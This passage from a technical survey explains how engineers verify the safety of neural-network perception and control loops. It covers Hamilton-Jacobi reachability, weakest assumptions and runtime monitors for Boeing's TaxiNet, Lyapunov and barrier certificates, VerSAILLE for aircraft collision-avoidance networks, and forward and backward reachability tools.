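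Many safety arguments don't state such an assumption. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that assumptions about perception accompany safety guarantees less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance. It suggests that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. Assume-guarantee reasoning at least requires engineers to write the assumption down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach for newer systems and proposes error-bound contracts for perception. It adds that when engineers combine a probabilistic guarantee with others, they must keep its statistical assumptions.

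### Checking a controller against the worst errors

For a nonlinear plant, the first premise takes more than a line of arithmetic to check. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) check it in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They treat the estimation error as chosen by an opponent, who picks the most harmful error within the bound at every moment, and they calculate backwards from the unsafe states.

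On the example plant with u = −0.7ŝ and errors of up to 0.8, the opponent can move the car from x to a distance of 0.5|x| + 0.56 in one step. This distance exceeds 1 if |x| is above 0.88, so the opponent can force the car out of its lane in one step from there. It exceeds 0.88 if |x| is above 0.64, so the opponent can force the car out within two steps from those states. It can do so within three steps from any |x| above 0.16, and within four from anywhere in the lane, including the middle. With an error bound of 0.714, the opponent can't force the car out from any position in the lane.

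For continuous motion, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and the method computes a value V(s, t). This is the smallest safety margin that the opponent can force between time t and the end of the run, starting from state s. If V is positive, the system is safe from there. The central quantity in the calculation is the Hamiltonian,

H = min over e of ∇V · f(s, k(s + e)),

where k is the controller and ∇V points in the direction in which V increases fastest. The product is the rate at which the plant's motion changes V, and the opponent chooses e to make it as low as possible.

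If k is a simple formula, Lin and colleagues compute the minimum exactly. If k is itself a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound its actions over all estimates within the error bound, then take the minimum over that range. The range can include actions the network never takes, so false alarms are possible.

In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and has to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera, and a short formula turns the estimates into steering. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated test images and chose error bounds that cover a given share of them. They verified that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays within the 10-metre limit for 20 seconds with bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors. With bounds that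 cover 99.7%, the worst errors can take the aircraft off the runway, but the same formula with different constants remains safe.

The uncovered 0.32% matters because each run uses many images. At ten images per second, a 20-second run has 200 readings. If each reading had an independent 0.32% chance of exceeding the bounds, nearly half of all runs would contain at least one that did, and the proof wouldn't cover those runs. Most of them would probably still end safely, because the proof allows for the worst error at every moment and a real network's errors are rarely that bad.

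In the second experiment, a neural controller steers a lunar rover around obstacles in the dark. The bound on the position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until the rover switches on its headlights, which resets the error but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues compared the network with the conventional controller it had learned to imitate. The set of states they could not verify was larger for the network, partly because it imitates imperfectly and partly because the α,β-CROWN bounds are loose. They used the results to calculate how long the rover can safely drive before it has to switch on its headlights.

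For the conventional controller, they also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each point on a grid of states. The simulations missed many unsafe states from which the Hamilton-Jacobi method found a sequence of errors leading to a collision.

On a simplified rover problem, they compared their method with NNV, a tool that propagates over-approximated sets from step to step. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because NNV's approximation errors accumulated.

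The Hamilton-Jacobi method avoids much of that looseness by storing V at every point of a grid, but the size of the grid limits the plants it can handle. The taxiing problem, with three state variables, needed about a million grid points, and the rover problem, which has time as a fourth dimension, needed 100 million. At this resolution, each additional state variable multiplies the number of points by 100. The grid also makes V a numerical approximation, so verdicts are less certain for states very close to the boundary of the safe set than for states well inside it.

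## Computing what a perception network must guarantee

The bound |e| ≤ 0.714 keeps the example car in its lane, but it demands more accuracy than safety needs. With u = −0.7ŝ, the next position is 1.2x − 0.7ŝ, so the car stays in its lane exactly when

(1.2x − 1)/0.7 ≤ ŝ ≤ (1.2x + 1)/0.7.

In the middle of the lane, every estimate between −1.43 and 1.43 is safe. At the edge x = 1, the safe estimates run from 0.29 to 3.14, so the network can safely overestimate x by up to 2.14 but underestimate it by only 0.714.

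This range is the weakest assumption for the example plant. A car that starts in its lane stays there if and only if every estimate lies in the range for the car's true position at that moment. The bound |e| ≤ 0.714 is stricter, because it excludes some networks that would keep the car in its lane. In general, A is the weakest assumption for a component M and a property P if, for every other component N, M and N together satisfy P exactly when N satisfies A.

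In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues automated this calculation for systems with finitely many states. Their 2018 proposal had left open how a network's contract should relate to the safety of the whole system. The 2023 algorithm derives the contract from the safety property and models of the controller and plant. It doesn't need images or access to the network or camera.

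### The TaxiNet system

Their case study is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its perception network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers, five of them convolutional, and takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the aircraft. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a companion paper by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), reports average errors of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. Under the safety limits Boeing supplied, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

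The algorithm works on finite models, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided both quantities into intervals. On their coarsest grid, "centre" means within 2.7 metres of the line, and "far left" and "far right" cover the rest of the taxiway. "Straight" means a heading within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and "left" and "right" cover the larger angles up to 35 degrees. This gives nine cells. The controller picks one of three commands according to the cell that contains the network's estimate:

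| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Far right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The model of the aircraft's motion is just as simple. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. If it is heading straight and goes straight, it keeps its position. If it turns instead, it moves one position to that side and then heads that way. If it is already heading left or right, going straight moves it one position further in that direction, and turning back makes it head straight again without changing its position. Turning further in the direction it already heads takes it past 35 degrees, which is an error. Moving beyond the last position on either side is also an error.

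Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked this model with perfect perception and found no errors, so any later error must come from a wrong estimate. They then let the estimates take any value at any time, which covers every network, camera and kind of weather.

### The algorithm

Both models are labelled transition systems, which are graphs whose arrows carry the names of events. The events that matter here are the true states, which the aircraft's motion produces, and the estimates, which the network produces. The two kinds alternate. The algorithm has five steps:

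1. **Compose.** Run the controller and the aircraft model together, with an added error state for every violation of the safety limits. Hide the commands, so that only true states and estimates remain visible.
2. **Propagate errors backwards.** If the model can get from some point to the error state without another estimate, mark that point as an error too. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. **Determinize.** The same sequence of visible events may lead to several different points in the model. Merge those points into one, and mark the merged point as an error if any of its members is an error, because the sequence then doesn't guarantee safety.
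4. **Complete.** Wherever an event can't occur in the model, add an arrow for it to a new state that permits everything afterwards. An event that never happens needs no restriction.
5. **Remove the error state** and all arrows into it. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption.

In the second step, the algorithm propagates errors backwards through true states as well as hidden events, so every forbidden sequence ends in an estimate. The original version, which Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for ordinary software, propagated errors only through hidden events.

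Without this change, the algorithm could produce an assumption that a component satisfies by refusing to accept a true state, such as the aircraft being at the far right. Two software components can be designed so that one refuses a message from the other, but a perception component can't prevent the aircraft from being at the far right. It reads the true state and controls only its estimate, so the assumption has to restrict the estimate that sent the aircraft there.

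Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that the resulting assumption is the weakest, meaning that every network that keeps the system safe satisfies it. If the perception side violates the assumption, some run contains a forbidden sequence that ends in an estimate. The perception side must accept whatever true state comes next, so the run can continue to the error, and the system is unsafe.

### One specification in full

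The assumption describes whole sequences of events, but a second algorithm extracts local specifications from it. A local specification lists the acceptable estimates for one true state, regardless of what happened before.

When the aircraft is at the far right (2.7 to 8 metres from the line) and heading right (by 11.7 to 35 degrees), the only safe command is "turn left". A right turn takes it past the heading limit. Going straight moves it one position further right, off the taxiway. A left turn makes it head straight while it stays at the far right, and from there it can return to the centre.

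The controller's table contains that command three times. One of the three cells is the correct estimate, "far right, heading right". The other two are wrong but harmless: "centre, heading right" and "far right, heading straight". The remaining six estimates all lead to an error. Converted back to metres and degrees, with right as positive, the specification is:

if the true distance is 2.7 to 8 and the true heading is 11.7 to 35, then either

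- the estimated distance is −2.7 to 8 and the estimated heading is 11.7 to 35, or
- the estimated distance is 2.7 to 8 and the estimated heading is −11.7 to 11.7.

This is very different from a limit on error size. If the aircraft is 7.9 metres to the right, the network may place it 2.6 metres to the left, an error of 10.5 metres, as long as it estimates that the aircraft is heading right. But if the true values are 2.8 metres and 11.8 degrees, an estimate of 2.6 metres and 11.6 degrees violates the specification, because it falls in the cell "centre, heading straight" and the controller steers straight. A real aircraft would still have more than 5 metres of taxiway to its right. The violation comes from the coarse grid, which treats everything from 2.7 to 8 metres as one position.

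The same reasoning works for every other cell. In the model, the aircraft can reach seven of the nine cells, since it never arrives at the far right while heading left, or at the far left while heading right. When the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, all nine estimates are safe for the next step. Four other cells allow six estimates each, and the two in which the aircraft heads for the nearer edge allow three each. In total, 39 of the 63 combinations of a reachable true state and an estimate are safe, whereas requiring perfect accuracy would allow seven.

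Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that a network that meets all the local specifications also satisfies the weakest assumption, but a network can satisfy the weakest assumption without meeting them all. For example, a network that ignores its camera and always outputs "centre, heading straight" satisfies the weakest assumption, because the modelled aircraft starts in that cell, goes straight and never leaves it. The network violates the local specification for the far right, because its output doesn't change when the image shows the aircraft there. The model has no wind or uneven ground to push the aircraft off its line, so only the local specifications rule out this useless network.

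### A monitor that receives only estimates

Engineers can also use the assumption as a runtime monitor. The monitor tracks the sequence of estimates and, if an estimate violates the assumption, puts the aircraft into a fail-safe mode before the controller acts on that estimate. For an aircraft on the ground, stopping is an obvious fail-safe.

The full assumption refers to true states, though, and the system has a perception network because it can't read those directly. Another sensor may sometimes supply them. Otherwise, the true states have to be hidden along with the commands before the algorithm runs, which yields an assumption about estimates alone. Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that hiding events can only make the assumption stricter. In some systems, no sequence of estimates can then guarantee safety.

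They computed this estimates-only assumption for increasingly fine divisions of the distance, always with three headings, on a MacBook Air:

| Positions across the taxiway | States of controller and aircraft model | States of the assumption | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption stays small enough to run on any aircraft computer, but the time to compute it grew 28-fold between the last two rows. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that the controller treats the same way when finer grids take too long.

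The number of assumption states in every row equals the number of cells the aircraft can reach, which is three per position minus the two unreachable corners. The numbers match because the modelled aircraft starts in a known cell and each command has only one possible result, so the sequence of estimates determines the commands, and the commands determine the true state. The monitor in effect computes the aircraft's position by dead reckoning, so hiding the true states loses no information in this model. If an aircraft on a real taxiway moves differently from the model, the computed position drifts away from the true one and the guarantee no longer applies.

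Adding disturbances to the model fixes this but shows how strict such a monitor can become. Suppose that when the aircraft goes straight along the centre, a gust may push it to the far right and turn it right. After one such step, the aircraft could be in the centre or at the far right. Only a left turn is safe at the far right, so the monitor has to reject the estimate "centre, heading straight" even when it is correct. If the network's estimate leads to a left turn, the aircraft is next either at the far left heading left, where it must turn right, or at the far right heading straight, where turning right is unsafe. No estimate is safe in both cases, so the monitor has to stop the aircraft.

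Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, report this problem in practice. They tested several shields, which are run-time filters that block unsafe actions, on taxiing and three other tasks. One shield tracks every state the system could be in, ignoring how likely each is. It is sound, but they found that it may be too conservative to be usable. Their own shield keeps a set of probability distributions over the true state that fit the estimates so far, and allows an action only if it is safe enough under all of them. This gives a probabilistic guarantee over a limited number of steps, but the sound version of this shield was too slow for their largest models.

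A simpler shield uses only the current image. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, made a perception network for aircraft taxiing output a set of possible states, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state in the set. When no action qualifies, they suggest handing control back to a human. The chosen probability holds only if the images in operation resemble those used to calibrate the sets, and a shield can make them differ by changing where the aircraft goes.

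TaxiNet's own monitor would also stop the aircraft eventually. Păsăreanu and colleagues modeled the monitor together with error rates from 11,108 test images in PRISM, a tool that computes the probabilities of events in probabilistic models. They confirmed that the monitored system never breaks the two safety limits. But the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks they tried. The monitor's usefulness depends on how often an airport can tolerate an aircraft stopping on the taxiway.

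### Requirements for testing and training

Before deployment, the local specifications can serve as requirements for the network. Boeing has used TaxiNet's specifications to help draw up such requirements.

An engineer can easily test a network against a local specification by taking an image with a known true state and checking whether the network's estimate is on the list for that state. Testing against the full assumption requires a sequence of images, which a simulator can supply. In training, the specifications would relax the objective, because any harmless estimate would count as correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect that this freedom could produce a better network, but they left both testing and training to future work.

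In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) test perception systems against a contract that assigns a set of acceptable estimates to each true state. They object that weakest assumptions are "completely agnostic of the actual perception components", so the requirement may bear no relation to the errors a given network makes. They instead fit the centre and radius of each set to the network's sampled estimates, then check whether the plant stays safe for all estimates in the sets. If this check fails, their algorithm narrows the range of lighting and starting positions until the proof succeeds or it finds a counterexample.

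They applied this to an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. In both cases they found conditions under which the system provably meets its requirement, given the contract. They also found conditions, such as a low sun, that may make it unsafe.

Whether the network keeps to the contract remains a statistical question. If a fraction p̂ of n random samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true fraction is at least

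p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

An engineer needs about 34,500 samples to get within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. The result also depends on the distribution the samples come from, and it doesn't show what happens on the images that don't conform.

Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) did the closest work on training, in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to detect vehicles and pedestrians inside a driving simulator, and scored it by whether the simulated car then avoided collisions, kept a safe distance, braked only when needed, and kept moving when the road was clear. They compared this network with one trained only to detect objects accurately.

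On a new map in clear weather, the total violation score was 76 for the network trained on the rules and 106 for the other. In fog, which was not part of this training for either network, the scores were 129 and 479. In clear weather, the network trained on the rules correctly detected 84% of the objects in the car's own lane that affect the rules, compared with 54% for the other network, but only 58% of the remaining objects, compared with 66%. This supports the idea that a network can perform better when its training ignores harmless mistakes. However, Fan and colleagues took their scores from simulated drives instead of a computed assumption, so the result provides no guarantee.

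### Where the calculation stops

The algorithm ensures that the first premise of the assume-guarantee rule holds, but the second premise, that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, must still be shown. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal proof of this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Păsăreanu describes it as "difficult (impossible?)" in the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

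For TaxiNet itself, the premise appears to be false. If errors in distance and heading are independent, the measured error rates imply that the network identifies the cell "far right, heading right" correctly only 31% of the time. It gives a correct or harmless estimate 74% of the time, which is still far from always. An assumption of this kind is then of little further use. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts list obligations that ensure safety but can't quantify how safe a system is when its network doesn't meet them.

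Even with a more accurate network, nobody could give a verifier the set of all images that match "the true distance is 2.7 to 8". If a network received the distance and heading as two numbers instead of an image, its inputs would form a rectangle, and current verifiers could check the specification directly.

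## Proving safety when the network reads the state directly

If a network receives the state itself, as a few numbers, every part of the loop has a formula. One turn of the loop is then a single function of the state,

g(s) = f(s, π(s)),

and a verifier that accepts both f and π can prove input-output properties of g as it does for a network. The remaining task is to get from a statement about one turn to a statement about many.

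### Invariants as input-output properties

The invariance of a set S is an input-output property of g, with S as both the input set and the output set, so one "verified" answer can prove safety for unlimited time. For the example plant (next x = 1.2x + u, unsafe when |x| exceeds 1), the query for the whole lane is whether

−1 ≤ 1.2x + π(x) ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1.

Subtracting 1.2x gives a requirement on the network alone:

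−1 − 1.2x ≤ π(x) ≤ 1 − 1.2x.

At x = 1 the network may output anything from −2.2 to −0.2, and at x = 0 anything from −1 to 1. Within these limits, training can optimise for another goal, such as comfort.

In most systems, the set of states that aren't yet bad is not invariant. For example, if the state includes the car's sideways speed, a car moving outwards at the edge of the lane will leave the lane whatever the network does. An invariant has to exclude such states, so its boundary is often curved. Engineers usually describe the invariant as the set of states where some function V is below a level ρ.

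A Lyapunov function is a V that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is 0 at the target state, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

V(g(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s).

In the example plant with u = −0.7x and V(x) = x², each step divides V by four, so the condition holds for any κ up to 0.75. This proves both that the car stays safe and that it approaches the middle of the lane.

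A barrier function h proves only that the loop never leaves the set where h is at least 0. For a plant that moves continuously, where f gives the rate of change of the state, the condition is

∇h(s) · f(s, π(s)) ≥ −αh(s) wherever h(s) ≥ 0,

for some positive α. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes as the plant moves. Deep inside the set h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to 0 at the boundary, so h can't become negative.

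Curved sets cause a practical problem, because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets. Li and colleagues get around this by drawing a box B around the set and asking the verifier to prove that every s in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(s) ≥ ρ, or
- V(g(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s) and g(s) is in B.

States outside the set satisfy the first condition, so they need no further check. From a state inside the set, V decreases and stays below ρ, so the next state is also in the set. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box would be simpler, but that check often fails even when V is a valid certificate.

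At the target state, both sides of the Lyapunov inequality are 0, so any looseness in the verifier's bounds makes the check fail there. Engineers therefore leave a small region around the target out of the check. For continuous motion, the resulting theorem guarantees that the state enters this region and stays in it, but not that it converges to the target.

### Certificates for a pendulum

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) measures how large a region such a check can certify. The plant is a simulated pendulum that a motor must balance upright. The motor's maximum torque is only just enough to hold the pendulum horizontally, and a disturbance of up to a tenth of that maximum also acts on the pendulum. The controller is a small network with two memory variables, which bring the full state to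 four numbers.

They asked α,β-CROWN to prove two things for all states with V(s) ≤ ρ and all permitted disturbances d. One is that V is still at most ρ after the next step. The other is

V(next s) − V(s) ≤ γ²d² − |e|²,

where e contains the pendulum's angle and speed. Adding this inequality up over a whole run shows that the total squared deviation is at most V at the start plus γ² times the total squared disturbance. The certificate therefore also limits how far disturbances can push the pendulum around.

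An older method replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation and the torque limit with quadratic bounds, which turns the problem into a set of matrix inequalities. Junnarkar and colleagues compared the areas that the two methods certify in the plane of angle and speed:

| Method | Certified area (rad²/s) | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and same V | 8.2 | 9 |
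| α,β-CROWN, V retrained as a network | 10.8 | 36 |
| α,β-CROWN, V and controller retrained | 12.5 | 32 |

The last area is 78 times the first, but most of the gain comes from checking the same certificate with a tighter method. A gradient search found no violation in a slightly larger region of area 13.1, so a perfect verifier could certify little more for that controller and V. In a second experiment, the motor's output could differ arbitrarily from the command by up to 25%. The certified area grew from 0.80 to 8.1, and training and verification took almost two hours.

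These are long times for a four-dimensional state and a controller with eight neurons. The proofs also apply to a pendulum that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, which only approximates continuous motion.

The usual way to find V is to train it together with the controller, repeatedly searching for states that violate the condition and adding them to the training data. Li and colleagues instead put the verifier's own bounds, which are differentiable, into the training objective. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, this produced a model that α,β-CROWN could verify five times faster. Failing to find a V that passes the check does not show whether the loop is safe.

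### Reusing a control engineer's proof

For many machines, engineers have already worked out which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that turns this knowledge into a specification for the network. The method starts from a control envelope, which defines the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them.

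Adaptive cruise control gives a simple example. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and v the speed at which the gap is closing. The car can brake at up to B, and its controller picks a new acceleration a at least every T seconds. Full braking uses up a distance of v²/2B before the gap stops closing, so the car can avoid a crash as long as

p > v²/2B.

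This is the invariant. An acceleration a is safe if the inequality still holds after T seconds, when the gap has shrunk by vT + aT²/2 and the closing speed is v + aT:

p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/2B.

With B = 5 m/s², T = 1 second and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to brake. It needs a gap of more than 20 metres if it coasts for a second before braking, and more than 25.4 metres if it accelerates at 2 m/s² for that second. At 22 metres, the envelope therefore permits coasting but not accelerating at 2 m/s².

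VerSAILLE takes an envelope of this kind through three steps:

1. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The prover's logic, differential dynamic logic, handles differential equations directly, so the proof covers the continuous motion between decisions. It can do so even when the equations have no closed-form solution.
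2. A tool called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that says, for each state and action, whether the envelope permits the action. ModelPlex's usual purpose is to produce monitors that check a controller while it runs.
3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and for which the network picks an action that the formula forbids.

If no such state exists, the network always behaves like one of the controllers that the first step covered, so the loop is safe for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues proved this implication for a broad class of networks, including those with ReLU and sigmoid neurons. Only KeYmaera X has to analyse the differential equations, and it can do so without analysing the network.

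The third step is difficult. The cruise-control formula contains v², a² and the product of a and v, and real envelopes combine many such inequalities with "and" and "or". The verifiers that Teuber and colleagues built on accept only linear inequalities in a standard form. Their second method, Mosaic, makes it possible to use these verifiers on such formulas for networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks.

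Mosaic encloses each curved boundary in the specification between straight segments. It then divides the input space into tiles so that the specification becomes one standard query within each tile, and passes the tiles to an existing verifier, nnenum. Without tiling, a complicated specification can split into a very large number of cases. For the aircraft networks below, rewriting the formula naively could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

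A counterexample from nnenum may be false, because it may violate the straight-segment approximation but not the true curve. To check it, Mosaic takes the region around the counterexample where every ReLU stays either active or inactive, so that the network is a linear formula there. Mosaic substitutes that formula into the original specification and uses an algebraic solver to check whether any point in the region violates it. The solver's problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of neurons. Because this check is exact, Mosaic is complete.

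α,β-CROWN now accepts products too, so an engineer could give it a polynomial specification directly. It may still return "unknown" when the network comes very close to the boundary of the permitted actions, which is where Mosaic's exact step helps.

### Aircraft that climb or descend

The largest test of VerSAILLE used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They belong to the same family of systems as ACAS Xu, which advises turns. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and picks one of nine advisories, and the previous advisory determines which network is in use. Earlier researchers had proved a safe envelope for this problem in differential dynamic logic, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it and its invariant.

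The check covered the full range of inputs for an intruder in level flight: height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. Two networks passed, the ones for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", and each took about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" network passed only because of the exact step, since the straight-line approximation produced false counterexamples.

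The other six networks failed. Mosaic took between two minutes and an hour and a half to find the first violation in each network, and up to five and a half hours per network to list every region of violations. The lists contain between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. Engineers could use them to retrain the networks or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

Every violation of the envelope is something the network really does, but whether it leads to an accident depends on how cautious the envelope is. In the cruise-control example, a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² for a second from a gap of 22 metres can no longer stop in time. A stricter envelope would also forbid harmless actions. For the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues traced what some violations led to. In one case, a network that had advised a climb switched to advising a steep descent, which led to an avoidable near mid-air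 collision six seconds later.

The two successful proofs exclude the advisory "clear of conflict". When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found violations in those two networks as well.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. Checking a cruise-control network took between 47 and 300 seconds.

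The aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Local robustness verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only tiny parts of the input space, while this method covers all of it. Teuber and colleagues had trouble finding further case studies, mainly because few existing neural controllers are safe for unlimited time.

VerSAILLE is a good choice when the system must run indefinitely and the control literature already contains an envelope. Without one, someone must first prove an envelope safe, which takes expertise in both control and theorem proving.

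### A specification that is already linear

Sirman and colleagues avoided the need for a tool like Mosaic by finding a linear specification for their vancomycin controller, whose proof for unlimited time reduces to a property of a single dose. The drug's concentration follows a curve made of two exponentials, but the height of its peak is simply proportional to the dose. If K is the rise per unit of dose, the network is safe when

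c + K·π(c, temperature, white blood cells, age, weight) ≤ C

for every concentration c from 0 to the limit C and every permitted value of the other inputs. K depends on how fast a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. Once these rates are fixed it is an ordinary number, so the inequality is linear in the network's inputs and output.

The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and chooses a dose every 12 hours. Sirman and colleagues wrote the specification once in Vehicle, which translates it into queries for the network verifier Marabou and a statement that Rocq can use. The Rocq proof holds for all patients whose dosing interval is at least as long as the drug takes to peak, but the network query has to use a particular patient's rates.

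It is hard to join such tools without gaps. To check "at most C", Marabou would have to search for a value strictly greater than C, and it can't handle that strict inequality. Sirman and colleagues therefore require "less than C" for concentrations up to 99% of the limit. For higher concentrations, they require a dose below some tiny amount, which they count as zero. Rocq also accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a proof it can check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole argument.

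The specification limits only overdosing, so a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

### Following the reachable set

For a finite task that starts from a small set of states, engineers can compute the reachable sets step by step instead of finding an invariant. The simplest version stores each set as a box. The tool starts with a box around the initial states and bounds each component of g over that box. The resulting ranges form the next box.

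Errors build up in two ways. One comes from bounding the network and the plant separately. With u = −0.7x and starting states within ±0.8, the bound grows from ±1.52 after one step to ±2.89 after two and ±5.49 after three, while the true set shrinks to ±0.1 after three steps. Bounding g as a single function removes this error in this example.

The other kind of error, called wrapping error, comes from the shape of the stored set. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool stores each set as a box aligned with the axes. The true set never changes size, but a square turned by 45 degrees fits only into a box whose sides are 1.41 times as long, and the tool then turns that larger box. After ten steps, the box's sides are 32 times as long as those of the true set.

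One remedy is to keep the starting state as a symbol and express each later state in terms of it. The ten rotations then combine into a single rotation of 450 degrees, which maps the square exactly onto itself, and the error disappears. For a nonlinear plant, some error remains at every step, and the expression the tool must bound grows with the number of steps.

Verisig, the 2019 tool of Ivanov and colleagues, was an early way of analysing network and plant together. At that time, good tools existed for computing the reachable sets of differential equations, but they did not accept neural networks. Ivanov and colleagues noticed that a sigmoid neuron can itself be written as a differential equation. For a neuron with input z, let y start at ½ and follow

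dy/dt = z·y·(1 − y).

After one unit of time, y equals the sigmoid of z. Verisig converts the whole network into such differential equations, holds the plant's state fixed while the network's equations run, and passes the combined system to an existing tool. Ivanov and colleagues applied it to a quadrotor and a car that has to climb out of a valley. The method requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

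### Working from both ends

Reachability analysis can also start at the unsafe states and work backwards. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis, so that neither has to cover the whole time horizon.

Suppose the car in the example plant without steering starts between 0 and 0.45, and we want to know whether it stays in its lane for four steps. After two steps, it is between 0 and 0.648, which is the forward set. Working backwards, we find that a car leaves the lane in one step if |x| is above 0.833 and within two steps if |x| is above 0.694, which gives the backward set. The forward set does not reach 0.694, so the car is safe for four steps. For starting positions up to 0.5, the forward set extends to 0.72 and overlaps the backward set, and the car can in fact leave the lane on step four.

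For a nonlinear plant, both sets are approximations. To prove that the system avoids bad states, FABRIC needs an overapproximation of the backward set, which contains every state from which the system may reach a bad one. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs an underapproximation, which contains only states from which the system must reach the goal whatever the disturbances.

FABRIC computes the large sets with mixed-integer programs. It begins with the plant's entire operating range, computes a backward set, uses that as the new range, and repeats until the set stops shrinking. For the small sets, it looks for a box inside the large set and uses forward analysis to confirm that every state in the box reaches the goal.

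Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so they make up at most a quarter of the horizon. For a simplified car with a horizon of 50 steps, the analysis used 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues found that their backward sets were significantly better than those of earlier tools, and that combining them with forward analysis worked better than forward analysis alone.

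### Branch-and-bound over the whole run

*Closing the Loop* removes the mixed-integer programs, which scale poorly to large networks. Akinwande and colleagues unroll the loop into one large graph that contains a copy of the network and the plant for each time step, then analyze it with the bound propagation and branch-and-bound that modern network verifiers use. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between flat surfaces, as α,β-CROWN encloses a ReLU between two lines.

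CLIPPER first computes a quick chain of boxes. If the boxes are too loose to prove the specification, it computes tighter bounds in terms of the starting state and can split the problem into pieces. It can split the starting states, the neurons, or the state at an intermediate time, for example into runs that are left or right of the centre at step 15. Splitting at an intermediate time gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, with 96 pieces in both cases.

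Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of an annual competition for closed-loop tools. Some of the results, in seconds, were:

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 |
| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | inconclusive | unsupported |
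| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |

OvertPoly is the mixed-integer method that FABRIC builds on. CORA uses zonotopes, which are sets with slanted sides. Zonotopes suit the car and navigation problems because the sets there rotate as the vehicle turns, which causes wrapping error in CLIPPER's boxes. CORA did worse on problems with more state variables.

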